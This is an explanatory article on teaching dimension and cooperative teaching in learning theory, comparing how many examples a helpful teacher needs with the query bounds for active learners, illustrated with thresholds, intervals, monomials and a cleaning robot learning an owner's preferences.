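# Teaching dimension and cooperative teaching: how a helpful teacher gets below the limits on learning by asking

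## What does it mean to learn from a teacher instead of from questions?

Teaching dimension is the number of labelled examples that a helpful teacher, who already knows a rule, must show a learner before the learner can be sure of it. The term comes from computational learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs to get a rule right. Cooperative teaching is the wider study of pairs in which one side knows the answer and both want the other side to learn it. Most of learning theory deals with a learner on its own, which either takes whatever data comes or asks for the data it wants, and theorists have proved lower limits on how many examples it needs in each case. A learner with a helpful teacher can often succeed with fewer. For AI safety, the relevant case is one in which the rule is what a person values and the learner is a machine that will act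 on what it has learned.

The count matters because someone has to supply the labels. Labelling ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million pictures behind much of the progress in image recognition, took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to Zhu (2023) in *Interactive Machine Learning*. Judgements about what people want are even harder to collect, since often only one person can give them.

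### Hypotheses, consistency and the VC dimension

An instance is anything that can be labeled, such as an email, a photograph, or a point on a line. A hypothesis labels every instance positive or negative, and a concept class is the set of candidate hypotheses. One hypothesis in the class is the target, the true rule. The learner starts out knowing the class but not which hypothesis is the target.

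In a class of thresholds on five points, numbered 1 to 5, each hypothesis labels every point from some position onward positive and every earlier point negative. The positives can begin at any of the five points, so the class contains five of the 32 possible labelings. A hypothesis is consistent with a set of examples if it gives each of them the label shown. If the learner sees that point 2 is negative, the thresholds at 1 and 2 are ruled out and those at 3, 4 and 5 remain. If the learner then sees that point 4 is positive, only 3 and 4 remain, and the label of point 3 will decide between them. The standard name for the set of remaining hypotheses, used by Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, is the version space. In this view, learning shrinks the version space until one hypothesis is left or the remaining ones differ too little to matter.

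How fast it shrinks under random examples depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of instances that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can make any single point positive or negative, but no threshold makes the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which make one unbroken stretch positive and everything outside it negative, can produce all four patterns on two points. They cannot make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative, so their VC dimension is 2. Flat boundaries in a space of *d* dimensions have VC dimension *d* + 1.

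The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. It matters because the labels of all but one of those points reveal nothing about the last. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) cites a theorem by Blumer and colleagues that makes this precise by showing that, for a given accuracy and confidence, the VC dimension determines how many random examples learning takes.

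### A threshold among a million points

The instances a learner sees labelled can be chosen at random, by the learner, or by a teacher who knows the target. Zhu and colleagues compare these three methods on the task of learning a threshold. In a larger version of the five-point example, the row has a million points and the positives begin at point 637,204.

A learner that learns from random draws has to wait for points to land near the boundary. After *n* draws, the points it has seen are about 1/*n* of the line apart, and the threshold could be anywhere between the last negative and the first positive. Its error therefore shrinks as 1/*n*, so if it may mislabel one point in a thousand, it needs on the order of a thousand examples.

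The figure comes from simple arithmetic. If the learner places its threshold at the lowest positive point it has seen, it is close enough once one draw lands among the 1,000 points starting at the true threshold. Each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing there, so the chance that every draw misses is about 37% after a thousand draws and about 5% after three thousand. To get the threshold exactly right, the learner has to draw both 637,203 and 637,204, which takes a million and a half draws on average if repeats are allowed.

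An active learner, which doesn't know the target but chooses which instance to have labelled next, does far better. It asks about point 500,000, gets the label "negative", and discards the lower half of the candidates. It then asks about point 750,000, gets "positive", and has 250,000 left. Ten questions leave at most 977 candidates, which is within the permitted error of one in a thousand, and twenty leave only one, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. *Activized Learning* (2011) treats this as the classic case for active learning, in which a kind of binary search needs only log₂(*m*) + 1 requests to reach the accuracy that a passive method gets from *m* labels. No questioner can guarantee finding the target in fewer than twenty questions, since no yes-or-no question is sure to remove more than half of the remaining candidates.

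The teacher shows two examples. Point 637,203 is negative, which rules out every threshold at or below it, and point 637,204 is positive, which rules out every threshold above it, so only one hypothesis remains. If the line had a billion points, the active learner would need 30 questions, while the teacher would still need only two examples.

The active learner's twenty questions must include those same two points for it to be certain of the answer. It uses the other eighteen to find them. Goldman and Kearns observe that any list of questions and answers that identifies the target is also a list of examples a teacher could have shown, so the best teacher never needs more examples than the best questioner needs questions. The gap between them comes from who chooses the instance. A learner that picks point 500,000 itself learns only from the label, but when a teacher picks point 637,204, the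 learner also learns from the position.

Thresholds are easy to teach. Goldman and Kearns also describe classes in which some target needs nearly as many examples as the class has hypotheses, however well the teacher chooses them. The learner in the threshold example only discards hypotheses that are inconsistent with the examples, and makes no use of the fact that a teacher chose them.

### From oracles to teachers

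Learning theory had already used the word "teacher" for a more limited role. In the framework that Dana Angluin introduced, which *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still takes as its starting point, the learner chooses what to ask and a "minimally adequate teacher" answers. The learner can ask two kinds of question: whether a given item belongs to the target, and whether its current guess is right.

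Shinohara and Miyano, in *Teachability in Computational Learning* (1990; journal version in *New Generation Computing*, 1991), remarked that conventional theory defined the teacher as an oracle for the learner, and studied learning from the teacher's side instead. They first required only that the number of examples be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Under that requirement, hand-picked examples made no additional classes learnable compared with random ones, which led them to say "in some sense that teachers are worthless". A difference appeared when they also limited the learner's computing time, given a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

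They then called a class "teachable by examples" if every target has a small set of examples, called a key, that leads every consistent learner to it. They showed that finding the smallest key is NP-complete, so even a teacher who knows the target has no known way to find it quickly in general. A greedy method finds a key whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

Goldman and Kearns developed the same framework independently, presenting it at a workshop in 1991 and publishing it in a journal in 1995. They treated teachability as a number rather than a yes-or-no property. This number, the teaching dimension, is the fewest examples that suffice to teach the hardest target in the class.

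The later field of machine teaching still assumes a teacher who knows the target, but changes nearly every other assumption. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) treats teaching as an optimisation problem that weighs the learner's future errors against the teacher's effort, with the original teaching dimension as a special case. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extends the teaching dimension to support vector machines, ridge regression and logistic regression. These common methods select a single hypothesis by optimisation, whereas learners in the older theory keep every hypothesis consistent with the examples.

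That change means the best example depends on how the learner will interpret it, as Zhu and colleagues show with a small example. A learner has to find the slope of a straight line through the origin, and the true slope is 1. The teacher shows one point on the line, at *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. Ordinary least squares returns the correct slope, but ridge regression, which penalises steep slopes, returns one half if the penalty weight is 1. To teach the ridge learner the correct slope with one point at *x* = 1, the teacher has to show *y* = 2, which is not on the line. Goldman and Kearns rule this out by allowing only true labels and requiring examples that work on any consistent learner.

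### When the rule is what somebody values

When a learner is taught human values, the hypotheses are reward functions, which score each outcome, and the examples are choices. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study a robot that learns how someone wants a table laid. The robot describes an arrangement by a list of features, such as where the cup stands relative to the plate, and models the reward as a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. If the person prefers arrangement A to arrangement B, the robot discards every set of weights *w* that scores B higher, keeping those for which *w* · (features of A − features of B) ≥ 0. Each comparison therefore divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and rules out one side, as a labelled example rules out hypotheses.

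*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a person who never errs, demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops also reduce to inequalities of this form. A comparison yields one inequality, while a demonstration yields many because it implies that what the person did was at least as good as each available alternative. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities so far make up a feasible region, which is the version space.

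When there is only one trade-off to learn, the problem is again to find a threshold. Suppose a robot carrying coffee has to find out how many extra seconds its owner would accept to keep the cup well away from a laptop. It can propose detours of different lengths and halve the range with each answer. Or the owner can send it on a nine-second detour and refuse an eleven-second one, which tells the robot that the limit is between nine and eleven seconds. Real owners are less exact, so Larian and colleagues include a parameter for how reliably a person's choices follow their reward. When choices are noisy, each one makes some reward weights less likely but rules none out.

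An owner who knows the answer can sometimes just state it instead of teaching it through examples. But Zhu and colleagues point out that a person can know everything about how a rule should behave and still be unable to write it down in the terms the machine uses. Their example is someone who wants to extract certain information from web pages and can provide excellent examples of it, but can't write the model that would find it. Similarly, most people could pick an informative pair of table settings even though few could state the weights of their own reward function.

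Yet in most work on learning rewards, the person still answers the learner's questions. Mirenzi and Admoni complain that the field casts the human as a "passive oracle", and Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, make much the same complaint about how machine learning in general uses experts. Their remedy is to ask richer questions, such as requests to rank several items. These get more information from each answer, but the learner still asks them. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) works out which features a person's teaching left underspecified, then chooses comparisons to clarify them. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), an algorithm picks the pairs of chatbot replies that human labellers will judge, favouring near-ties, and the paper supports the method with a lower bound on the number of labels needed.

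Limits on learning by asking usually assume a person who judges the examples they are given and has no say in which ones they get. Cooperative teaching lets the person choose the examples. This requires more of the person, who must know the target well enough to choose suitable examples and, as Mirenzi and Admoni stress, must have a fair idea of what the learner already believes.

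## What limits a learner that chooses its own questions?

A learner that asks questions has to choose each one before it knows the answer, which is why the learner with a row of a million points could not go straight to point 637,204. Most limits on learning by asking come from this constraint, however clever the learner is.

### At most one bit per answer

Suppose a learner spreads its belief over the remaining hypotheses and asks about some instance. Let *m* be the share of its belief in hypotheses that label the instance positive. The answer is "positive" with probability *m*, which leaves only those hypotheses, and "negative" with probability 1 − *m*, which leaves only the others.

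Information theory counts each halving of the belief as one bit. An answer that had probability *p* leaves a share *p* of the belief standing, so it is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits. If *m* is one eighth, "positive" is worth 3 bits but comes only one time in eight, and "negative" is worth about 0.19 bits. The average over both answers is the binary entropy:

*H*(*m*) = *m* · log₂(1/*m*) + (1 − *m*) · log₂(1/(1 − *m*))

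For *m* = 1/8 this comes to about 0.54 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at *m* = 1/2. The belief shrinks by a factor of 1/*m* with probability *m* and by a factor of 1/(1 − *m*) with probability 1 − *m*, so the average factor is 1 + 1 = 2 whatever *m* is. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the average gain is at most log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

A teacher's examples are not bound by this limit because the teacher knows the label before choosing the instance. Once the learner has seen that point 637,203 is negative, 362,797 thresholds remain. The example "637,204 is positive" then removes all but one of them, a gain of about 18.5 bits. If the learner had instead asked for the label of 637,204, it would have had one chance in 362,797 of hearing "positive". It would almost always have heard "negative" and ruled out a single threshold, so the question would yield about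 0.00005 bits on average.

The one-bit ceiling implies a minimum number of questions. If *N* hypotheses are equally likely, the learner starts log₂ *N* bits short of certainty and gains at most one bit per question on average, so it needs at least log₂ *N* questions on average. Counting gives the same minimum for the worst case, without reference to the learner's beliefs. There are at most 2 to the power *q* possible series of *q* yes-or-no answers, and a learner that always ends up certain needs a different series for each hypothesis, so *q* must be at least log₂ *N*. Wang and Dughmi (2026) rely on the one-bit ceiling in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* when they call a logarithmic number of questions essentially optimal. The same arithmetic applies to reward functions once someone has decided how finely to distinguish them.

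### One object in a thousand

A learner can only get near the counting bound if it can find questions that split its belief roughly in half, and some classes have almost none. Suppose a cleaning robot has to learn which of the 1,000 objects in a house, if any, must never be moved. It knows there is at most one, and it can point at an object and ask about it. If each object is a point, labeled positive when it must never be moved, the class has 1,001 hypotheses: one with no positive points, and 1,000 with exactly one. The counting bound is ten questions, and the VC dimension is 1, the same as for thresholds.

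If nothing in the house is off limits, the robot needs all 1,000 questions, whatever order it asks them in. Each "no" rules out only the hypothesis that the object it asked about is off limits. After 999 questions, the robot still can't tell whether the last object is off limits or nothing is, so it has to ask about that object too. If the robot starts with equal belief in all 1,001 hypotheses, its first question gives it about 0.011 bits of information on average.

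Goldman and Kearns describe a hard-to-teach class that reverses the labels of this one, so every point is positive except at most one. When the target is the hypothesis with every point positive, a teacher does no better than a learner that chooses its own questions. For any other target, the single negative example is enough.

### Intervals and straight boundaries

Much more ordinary classes contain the single-point class. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, found it inside the class of intervals. Let ε be the share of the data that the learner is allowed to mislabel, and cut the line into 1/ε pieces that each hold that share. The target might be the empty interval, which makes nothing positive, or an interval that covers exactly one piece. A question about a point in one piece reveals nothing about the others, so for some targets the learner needs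 on the order of 1/ε labels, about as many as it would need from random examples. If it is allowed to mislabel one point in a thousand, it needs roughly a thousand labels, compared with about ten for a threshold.

Dasgupta pictures these hypotheses as a star, with the empty interval at the centre and a spoke leading to each of the others. Each question rules out the hypothesis at the end of one spoke.

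The same problem arises for straight boundaries in the plane that don't have to pass through the origin. Dasgupta places the data on a circle around the origin. A line that misses the circle can make every point positive, while a line that cuts off a thin slice can make only the points in that slice negative. About 1/ε such slices fit around the circle without overlapping, so the learner has to ask about points in roughly half of them to identify the right one even half the time. The problem disappears if the line must pass through the origin, because every candidate then cuts the circle in half. For data spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions, earlier work that Dasgupta cites had shown that a learner needs at most on the order of *d* log(*d*/ε) labels to learn a boundary through the origin.

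The number of questions a learner needs depends heavily on which target is the true one. One of Dasgupta's schemes for the circle asks about random points until both labels have turned up, then finds the two ends of the positive stretch by binary search. The scheme also works for intervals. If the rarer label covers a share *w* of the data, the random stage takes about 1/*w* questions, and the search takes on the order of log(1/ε) more, where ε is the permitted error. With ε at one in a thousand, an interval covering a tenth of the line takes about 10 random questions and about 20 more to find its two ends. An interval covering a five-hundredth of the line takes about 500 random questions before the search can begin.

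Sometimes an excellent question exists but the learner is unlikely to come across it. Dasgupta shows this by moving the circle into three dimensions and adding a small amount of data from a second circle, placed so that each of the difficult boundaries cuts the second circle in half. The learner can use binary search on the second circle to find a positive and a negative point on the original one, and the rest of the learning is easy. But if only one data point in a million comes from the second circle, the learner has to look through about a million unlabelled points to find one worth asking about.

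That difficulty applies to learners that must pick their questions from a pool of existing data. Wang and Dughmi compare them with learners that may invent any instance they like. For straight boundaries in the plane, invention reduces the number of questions needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). A line that cuts the circle extends beyond it, so a few well-chosen questions about points away from the data can settle the labels of a fixed fraction of the data. The learner repeats this until few labels remain unknown. Intervals remain hard to learn because the labels outside a short interval don't show where it is. Wang and Dughmi acknowledge that invented questions also have a reputation for being impractical, since the learner may ask about an instance so unnatural that it is hard to interpret.

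### A complete set of answers is a teaching set

The teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of questions a learner needs in the worst case, because a teacher could have used the same answers as examples, as Goldman and Kearns observed. When a learner identifies the target that is hardest to teach, the answers must rule out every other hypothesis, or the learner could not be certain. The questions and answers therefore form a teaching set for that target, and no such set is smaller than the teaching dimension.

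A learner that chooses its own questions therefore needs at least log₂ *N* questions or the teaching dimension, whichever is larger. These bounds are 20 and 2 for thresholds on a million points, and 10 and 1,000 for the cleaning robot. In both cases, the larger number of questions is enough.

The counting bound and the teaching dimension can both be far lower than the number of questions a learner needs. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of the 1,000 objects is off limits. The counting bound is still ten, and the teaching dimension is only 1 because a teacher can just point to that object. But a robot that has to ask may need 999 questions, one for every object but the last.

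### Labellings that no hypothesis produces

Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, closed most of this gap with what is now called the extended teaching dimension. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) defines it over all labellings of the instances, including those that no hypothesis in the class produces. A specifying set for a labelling is a set of instances on which at most one hypothesis in the class agrees with the labelling. The extended teaching dimension is the smallest number *k* such that every labelling has a specifying set of at most *k* instances.

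For a labelling inside the class, a specifying set is a teaching set. The labellings outside the class account for the difference. When exactly one object is off limits, the labelling that marks no object off limits is outside the class. A specifying set for that labelling has to cover 999 of the 1,000 objects, because if it left out two, two hypotheses would still agree with it. So *k* is 999, which is the number of questions the robot needs.

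Every strategy needs at least *k* questions in the worst case, which occurs when the learner's questions are answered according to the labelling that is hardest to specify. While two or more hypotheses agree with all the answers so far, any of them could be the target, so the learner has to keep asking. Once at most one agrees, the instances the learner has asked about form a specifying set for that labelling, so there must be at least *k* of them.

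The same number gives an upper bound. Wang and Dughmi credit Hegedüs with an algorithm that halves the class using at most *k* questions. The learner first labels every instance as most of the remaining hypotheses would. This majority labelling may lie outside the class, but it still has a specifying set of at most *k* instances, and the learner asks about those. If every answer matches the majority, at most one hypothesis is left. If any answer differs, the learner can drop at least half of the hypotheses. Repeating this takes at most about *k* · log₂ *N* questions. For thresholds, *k* is 2, so the bound for a million points is about 40 questions, twice the number actually needed.

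These results concern a learner that has to identify the target exactly. Hanneke (2007), in *Teaching Dimension and the Complexity of Active Learning*, applied the idea to a learner that draws on a pool of data and may make some errors. This learner needs to find the labels that determine all the others in the pool. Hanneke derived upper and lower bounds on the number of labels from generalised versions of the extended teaching dimension. One of the upper bounds was the first nontrivial general one for persistent noise, where asking again returns the same wrong label.

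A standard active learner goes through the data one point at a time and requests a label only if the remaining hypotheses disagree about it. The labels it skips would not rule out any hypotheses, so the ones it requests leave the same version space as the full set of labels would. It therefore needs at least as many labels as the smallest subset that leaves that version space. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015) prove in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* that, with high probability, the number it requests exceeds this minimum by only logarithmic factors.

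Dasgupta's star determines which classes are easy to learn by asking. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define a class's star number as the largest number of points in any of its stars. A star consists of one hypothesis, the centre, and a set of points such that, for each point, some other hypothesis in the class disagrees with the centre there and agrees with it at all the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds, because only the last negative point and the first positive point can change label alone, and it has no limit for intervals.

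For learners that choose from a pool and get correct answers, every infinite class falls into one of two groups, depending on its star number. If the star number is finite, the number of labels needed grows like log(1/ε), and if it is infinite, some data and targets require a number on the order of 1/ε. Hanneke and Yang also proved that, on samples of a given size, the largest values of the teaching dimension and the extended teaching dimension both equal the star number, or the sample size if that is smaller. How hard a class is to teach with examples from a pool therefore also determines whether a learner can do well by asking about points in that pool.

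The connection no longer holds once learners may invent questions. Wang and Dughmi construct a class, based on functions made of four straight pieces, in which two well-chosen examples are always enough to determine the labels of a whole sample. A learner that may ask about any instance still needs a number of questions that grows as a power of 1/ε, because it doesn't know which two examples to ask about. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that a learner that invents its questions does well on an infinite class exactly when a fixed number of questions can always halve the remaining possibilities, but only one direction has been proved so far.

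### Finding a good hypothesis and knowing that it is good

The largest of these lower bounds apply when the learner must verify that its error is low enough before it stops. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, journal version 2010) separates two counts that earlier work had treated as one. The first is the number of labels a learner needs to output a hypothesis with a valid guarantee that its error is at most ε. The second is the number it needs for its hypothesis to have an error of at most ε, whether or not the learner can verify this.

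Their example is the class of intervals between 0 and 1, with data spread evenly. Much as in Dasgupta's scheme, the learner asks random questions until the first positive answer, then searches for the interval's two ends. When it has to stop, it outputs the smallest interval that contains all the positives it has seen. If the target is the empty interval, this output is perfect before the learner has asked anything. But guaranteeing that requires on the order of 1/ε labels, because the learner has to check a constant fraction of the 1/ε places where a short interval could lie. Finding a target of width *w* takes the same 1/*w* random questions and short search as before.

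Balcan and colleagues show that this extends beyond intervals. For every class with a finite VC dimension and every fixed target, some active learner reaches error ε with a number of labels that becomes negligible compared with 1/ε as ε shrinks. The improvement is exponential in many of the standard hard cases, including straight boundaries that miss the origin with evenly spread data. They also construct classes and data where it is not exponential, but describe these as somewhat contrived. *Activized Learning* proves that, without noise, any method that learns from random examples can be turned into an active one that eventually needs strictly fewer labels for every nontrivial target.

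This doesn't contradict Dasgupta, because the two analyses fix the target and the permitted error in opposite orders. Balcan and colleagues fix the target first and then let the permitted error shrink, so the 1/*w* questions of the random stage count as a constant. Dasgupta fixes the permitted error first and then looks for the worst target, which can be an interval only slightly wider than ε that still takes many questions to find.

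The cleaning robot may find the right answer with its first guess, that nothing is off limits. But to verify that guess, so that it can move every object in the house without risk, it has to ask about all 1,000 of them. If it acts on the guess before verifying it, it may do perfectly well, but neither the robot nor its owner can tell from the answers so far whether it will.

### What the bounds assume about whoever answers

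The bounds hold for any learner, but only if the person or system that answers behaves in a particular way:

- The answer is one of two labels. A question with more possible answers can be worth more, up to log₂ of their number. Someone who ranks four items chooses among 24 orders and can give up to 4.6 bits.

- Except for the counting bound, each question is about a single instance. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, in *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024), let the learner ask whether all the data in some region have a given label. The cleaning robot could then ask whether everything upstairs is safe to move, and it would need about ten questions instead of 1,000. Each answer is still worth at most one bit.

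- The answerer can label any instance the learner is allowed to ask about, including an invented one if the rules permit it.

- Every answer is correct. Dasgupta's bounds, the exact-identification results and the interval example all depend on this. Mistakes generally make things worse for the learner, and Hanneke and Yang find that under heavy noise all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels, so an easy class loses most of its advantage.

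- The answer depends only on the target and the instance. The answerer pays no attention to what the learner currently believes, and doesn't mention a mistake unless a question happens to touch on it.

- The answerer never chooses the instance. If the robot could announce its guess that nothing is off limits, and the owner could reply by naming the vase, one exchange would replace a search that might have taken 1,000 questions.

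## How few examples does a teacher need if the learner takes them at face value?

An owner who names the vase can save the cleaning robot a thousand questions. In general, how much a teacher saves depends on how the learner uses the examples. The simplest learner, like the one in the threshold example, takes them at face value. It discards hypotheses that the examples contradict and ignores the fact that a teacher chose the examples.

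### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

A teaching set for a hypothesis *c* in a class *C* is a set of correctly labelled examples with which *c*, and no other hypothesis in *C*, is consistent. Let TS(*c*) be the size of the smallest one. Goldman and Kearns define the teaching dimension as the largest of these sizes:

TD(*C*) = the maximum of TS(*c*) over all *c* in *C*

The teacher may use a different set for each target, so TS takes the smallest set for each *c*. The maximum is there because any hypothesis in the class could be the target.

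Goldman and Kearns worded the definition to rule out what they call collusion. A teacher and a learner who could plan ahead might number the hypotheses and the instances, and then name hypothesis 17 by showing instance 17, whatever its label. To prevent this, the definition requires the examples to work on any consistent learner, meaning any learner whose guess always fits the examples so far. Such learners may choose differently when several hypotheses fit, but a teaching set leaves only one, so they all guess the target. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025) states the same condition in terms of the version space, which must contain only the target once the learner has seen the examples.

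So the teacher and learner don't need to agree on how to read the examples. The order of the examples doesn't matter, and extra ones do no harm, because a correct label never rules out the target. Goldman and Kearns describe a variant by Jackson and Tomkins in which the teacher may tailor the examples to one learner, provided that no malicious teacher could make that learner accept a hypothesis that contradicts the examples it has seen. Even then, the teacher has to eliminate every hypothesis but one.

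Each example eliminates a fixed group of wrong hypotheses, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. Goldman and Kearns show that finding this smallest teaching set is equivalent to the set cover problem, and that it stays hard even if no instance is positive for more than three hypotheses. For many familiar classes, though, a simple method works.

### Four examples for an interval

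If the possible concepts are the non-empty intervals on a row of a million points, and the target runs from 400,000 to 600,000, the teacher can identify it with four examples. Two show that the end points are positive, and two show that the points just outside them, 399,999 and 600,001, are negative. Any interval that contains both end points also contains every point between them, and the negative examples rule out any interval that extends further.

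The teacher can't drop any of the four examples. Without the negative at 399,999, an interval one point longer would also fit, and without the positive at 400,000, an interval one point shorter would. In general, a target needs a separate example for every hypothesis that differs from it at only one point, and this interval has four such neighbours. Intervals at the edge of the row or with a single point need fewer examples, so the teaching dimension is 4. Goldman and Kearns prove more generally that boxes in *d* dimensions take 2 + 2*d* examples: two opposite corners, and one negative point just outside each of the 2*d* faces.

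A learner that asks its own questions may need at least 999,999 of them, because the class includes every interval with a single point, and finding that point can mean checking the points one by one. The counting bound is only 39, since there are about 500 billion intervals. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding a first positive point. If the teacher supplied one and then only answered questions, the learner could find both ends by binary search in fewer than 40 questions.

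A teacher can always use these four examples only if it may show any point in the row. Suppose instead that the teacher has to choose from a pool of 1,000 points and the target is a single point outside the pool. Every point in the pool is then negative. Each is also the only pool point in some interval, so the teacher has to show all 1,000 to settle the pool's labels. This is why intervals can have a teaching dimension of 4 and an unbounded star number, which Hanneke and Yang measure on whatever sample is available. They remark that leaving out a few highly informative points can increase the count substantially.

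### Rules made of conditions

A monomial is a rule that makes an instance positive when certain conditions all hold. Goldman and Kearns give a worked example with five yes-or-no features, which can stand for a robot learning when it may vacuum a room. The rule is that nobody may be asleep, the door must be open and it must be daytime. The window and the radio don't matter. Five examples teach it:

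| Somebody asleep | Door open | Window open | Radio on | Daytime | May vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |

A rule can require each feature to be "yes", require it to be "no", or ignore it, so the robot starts with 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. After the first example, the rule can only require the value shown for each feature or ignore that feature, which leaves 32 rules. The second example changes the window and the radio without changing the label, so neither is a condition, and 8 rules remain. Each of the last three examples changes one feature of the first example and the label becomes "no", so that feature must be a condition. The number of possible rules falls to 4, then 2, then 1.

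For a rule with *r* conditions on *n* features, this recipe takes *r* + 2 examples, or *n* + 1 if every feature is a condition, because a single positive example is then enough. Goldman and Kearns show that no smaller set of examples works. If the teacher gave fewer negative examples than there are conditions, a rule built from one violated condition per negative example would fit all the examples but lack at least one condition of the target. If the teacher gave only one positive example, the learner couldn't rule out that an irrelevant feature was a condition that happened to hold.

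Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, used this class with six features to illustrate how much good teaching could reduce the number of examples a learner needs. They report that the learner needs at most 7 examples from the best teacher, while random selection takes 96 to give it a 95% chance of at most 10% error. A learner that asks questions until it is certain needs 10 to 64.

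That range comes from bounds that apply to any class. With 3⁶ = 729 rules, the counting bound is 10, and there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible situations to ask about. The worst case for monomials is almost at the top of the range. For each of the 64 situations, the class contains a rule with six conditions that only that situation satisfies. A learner that hears "no" every time therefore needs 63 questions to be sure which situation is left. The hardest targets take nine times as many labels to learn by asking as by teaching.

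Short rules take far fewer questions to learn. With two conditions, a quarter of all situations are positive, so a learner asking at random finds one after about four questions on average. The learner then changes one feature of that situation at a time, and the features whose change makes the label negative are the conditions. This takes six more questions, for a total of about ten.

In the same procedure, the teacher only has to give one positive example and then answer the learner's six questions. That makes seven labels, the fewest any teacher could guarantee for this class. Teaching beats asking only because of that one positive example, which a learner on its own may have to search all 64 situations to find. Cakmak and Thomaz propose a method much like this, in which the teacher supplies an example whenever the learner doesn't have a question.

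### Flexible classes can be easy to teach and simple ones hard

The VC dimension of a class determines how many random examples a learner needs, but it does not reliably predict how many examples a teacher needs. Goldman and Kearns show that the VC dimension can be much larger or much smaller than the number a teacher needs.

The class of all 1,024 ways of labelling ten points has VC dimension 10. Its teaching dimension is also 10, because changing the label of any one point gives another hypothesis in the class. We can add 1,024 new points, one for each hypothesis, with each new point positive for its own hypothesis and negative for all the others. The VC dimension is still 10, because labelling eleven points in every possible way would take 2,048 hypotheses. But the teaching dimension drops to 1, because the teacher only has to show the target's own point. A learner that asks questions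 still needs ten, which it can ask about the original ten points.

The extra point identifies its hypothesis because its positive label contradicts every other one. This distinguishes it from the numbering scheme that Goldman and Kearns ruled out, and it means that a learner can interpret the point correctly without any prior agreement with the teacher.

The single-point class, in which at most one of *m* points is positive, goes the other way: its VC dimension is 1 and its teaching dimension is *m*. No class of that size has a larger teaching dimension, because a teacher can always eliminate the wrong hypotheses one at a time. Goldman and Kearns refine this into the bound

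TD(*C*) ≤ VCD(*C*) + |*C*| − 2^VCD(*C*)

where |*C*| is the number of hypotheses. If the class can label *d* points in every possible way, showing those *d* points eliminates all but one of some 2ᵈ hypotheses, and at most one further example is needed for each of the others. For 1,000 single points the bound is 1 + 1,001 − 2 = 1,000, which is exactly the teaching dimension.

This large number is due to one hypothesis, the all-negative one. Without it, the teaching dimension of the single-point class falls from *m* to 1, whereas removing one hypothesis never lowers a VC dimension by more than 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that every class with the largest possible teaching dimension contains a hypothesis whose removal lowers that dimension to 1.

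One response is to average the number of examples over all targets instead of taking the worst case. With 1,000 single points, the average is just under 2 examples. Lee, Servedio and Wan study this average in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* because the worst case is exponential for many interesting classes. But this average suits only a teacher who expects each target equally often, and an owner with nothing to forbid may be common.

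*Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) cites earlier proofs that the average teaching set size can also exceed any bound based on the VC dimension. Kuhlmann proved in 1999 that every class of VC dimension 1 has a hypothesis with a teaching set of one example. But it is still unknown whether the teaching set for the easiest hypothesis to teach is always at most a constant times the VC dimension.

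### When there is nothing to point at

The single-point class also shows that a teacher sometimes needs as many examples as the learner would need questions. When the cleaning robot knows that at most one object is off limits, an owner who wants to protect the vase needs only one example. An owner with nothing to protect has to label all 1,000 objects as safe, the same number the robot would have had to ask about.

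The owner knows the target and can choose any example, but neither advantage helps here because every available example eliminates exactly one wrong hypothesis. In the worst case, this teacher does no better than a learner who asks questions.

A person in the robot's place would stop much sooner. An owner who wanted to protect the vase would naturally have pointed at it, so one who starts by showing that a mug is safe probably has nothing to protect. A learner that knows it is being taught can draw this conclusion after one example. The face-value learner doesn't consider why the owner chose the mug, so it can't rule out that the vase is off limits. Goldman and Kearns acknowledge that some targets that seem easy to teach become extremely difficult because the teacher must succeed with every consistent learner.

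Longer rules have the same difficulty. Suppose a rule lists several alternatives, each requiring a set of features, and an instance is positive if it satisfies at least one alternative. Goldman and Kearns show that a teacher needs at most one example per alternative plus one for each feature it requires, so three alternatives with seven requirements in total take at most ten examples. But this works only if the learner already knows how many alternatives there are. The teacher can prove that another alternative exists by showing an instance that satisfies it, but has no similarly short way to prove that there are no more.

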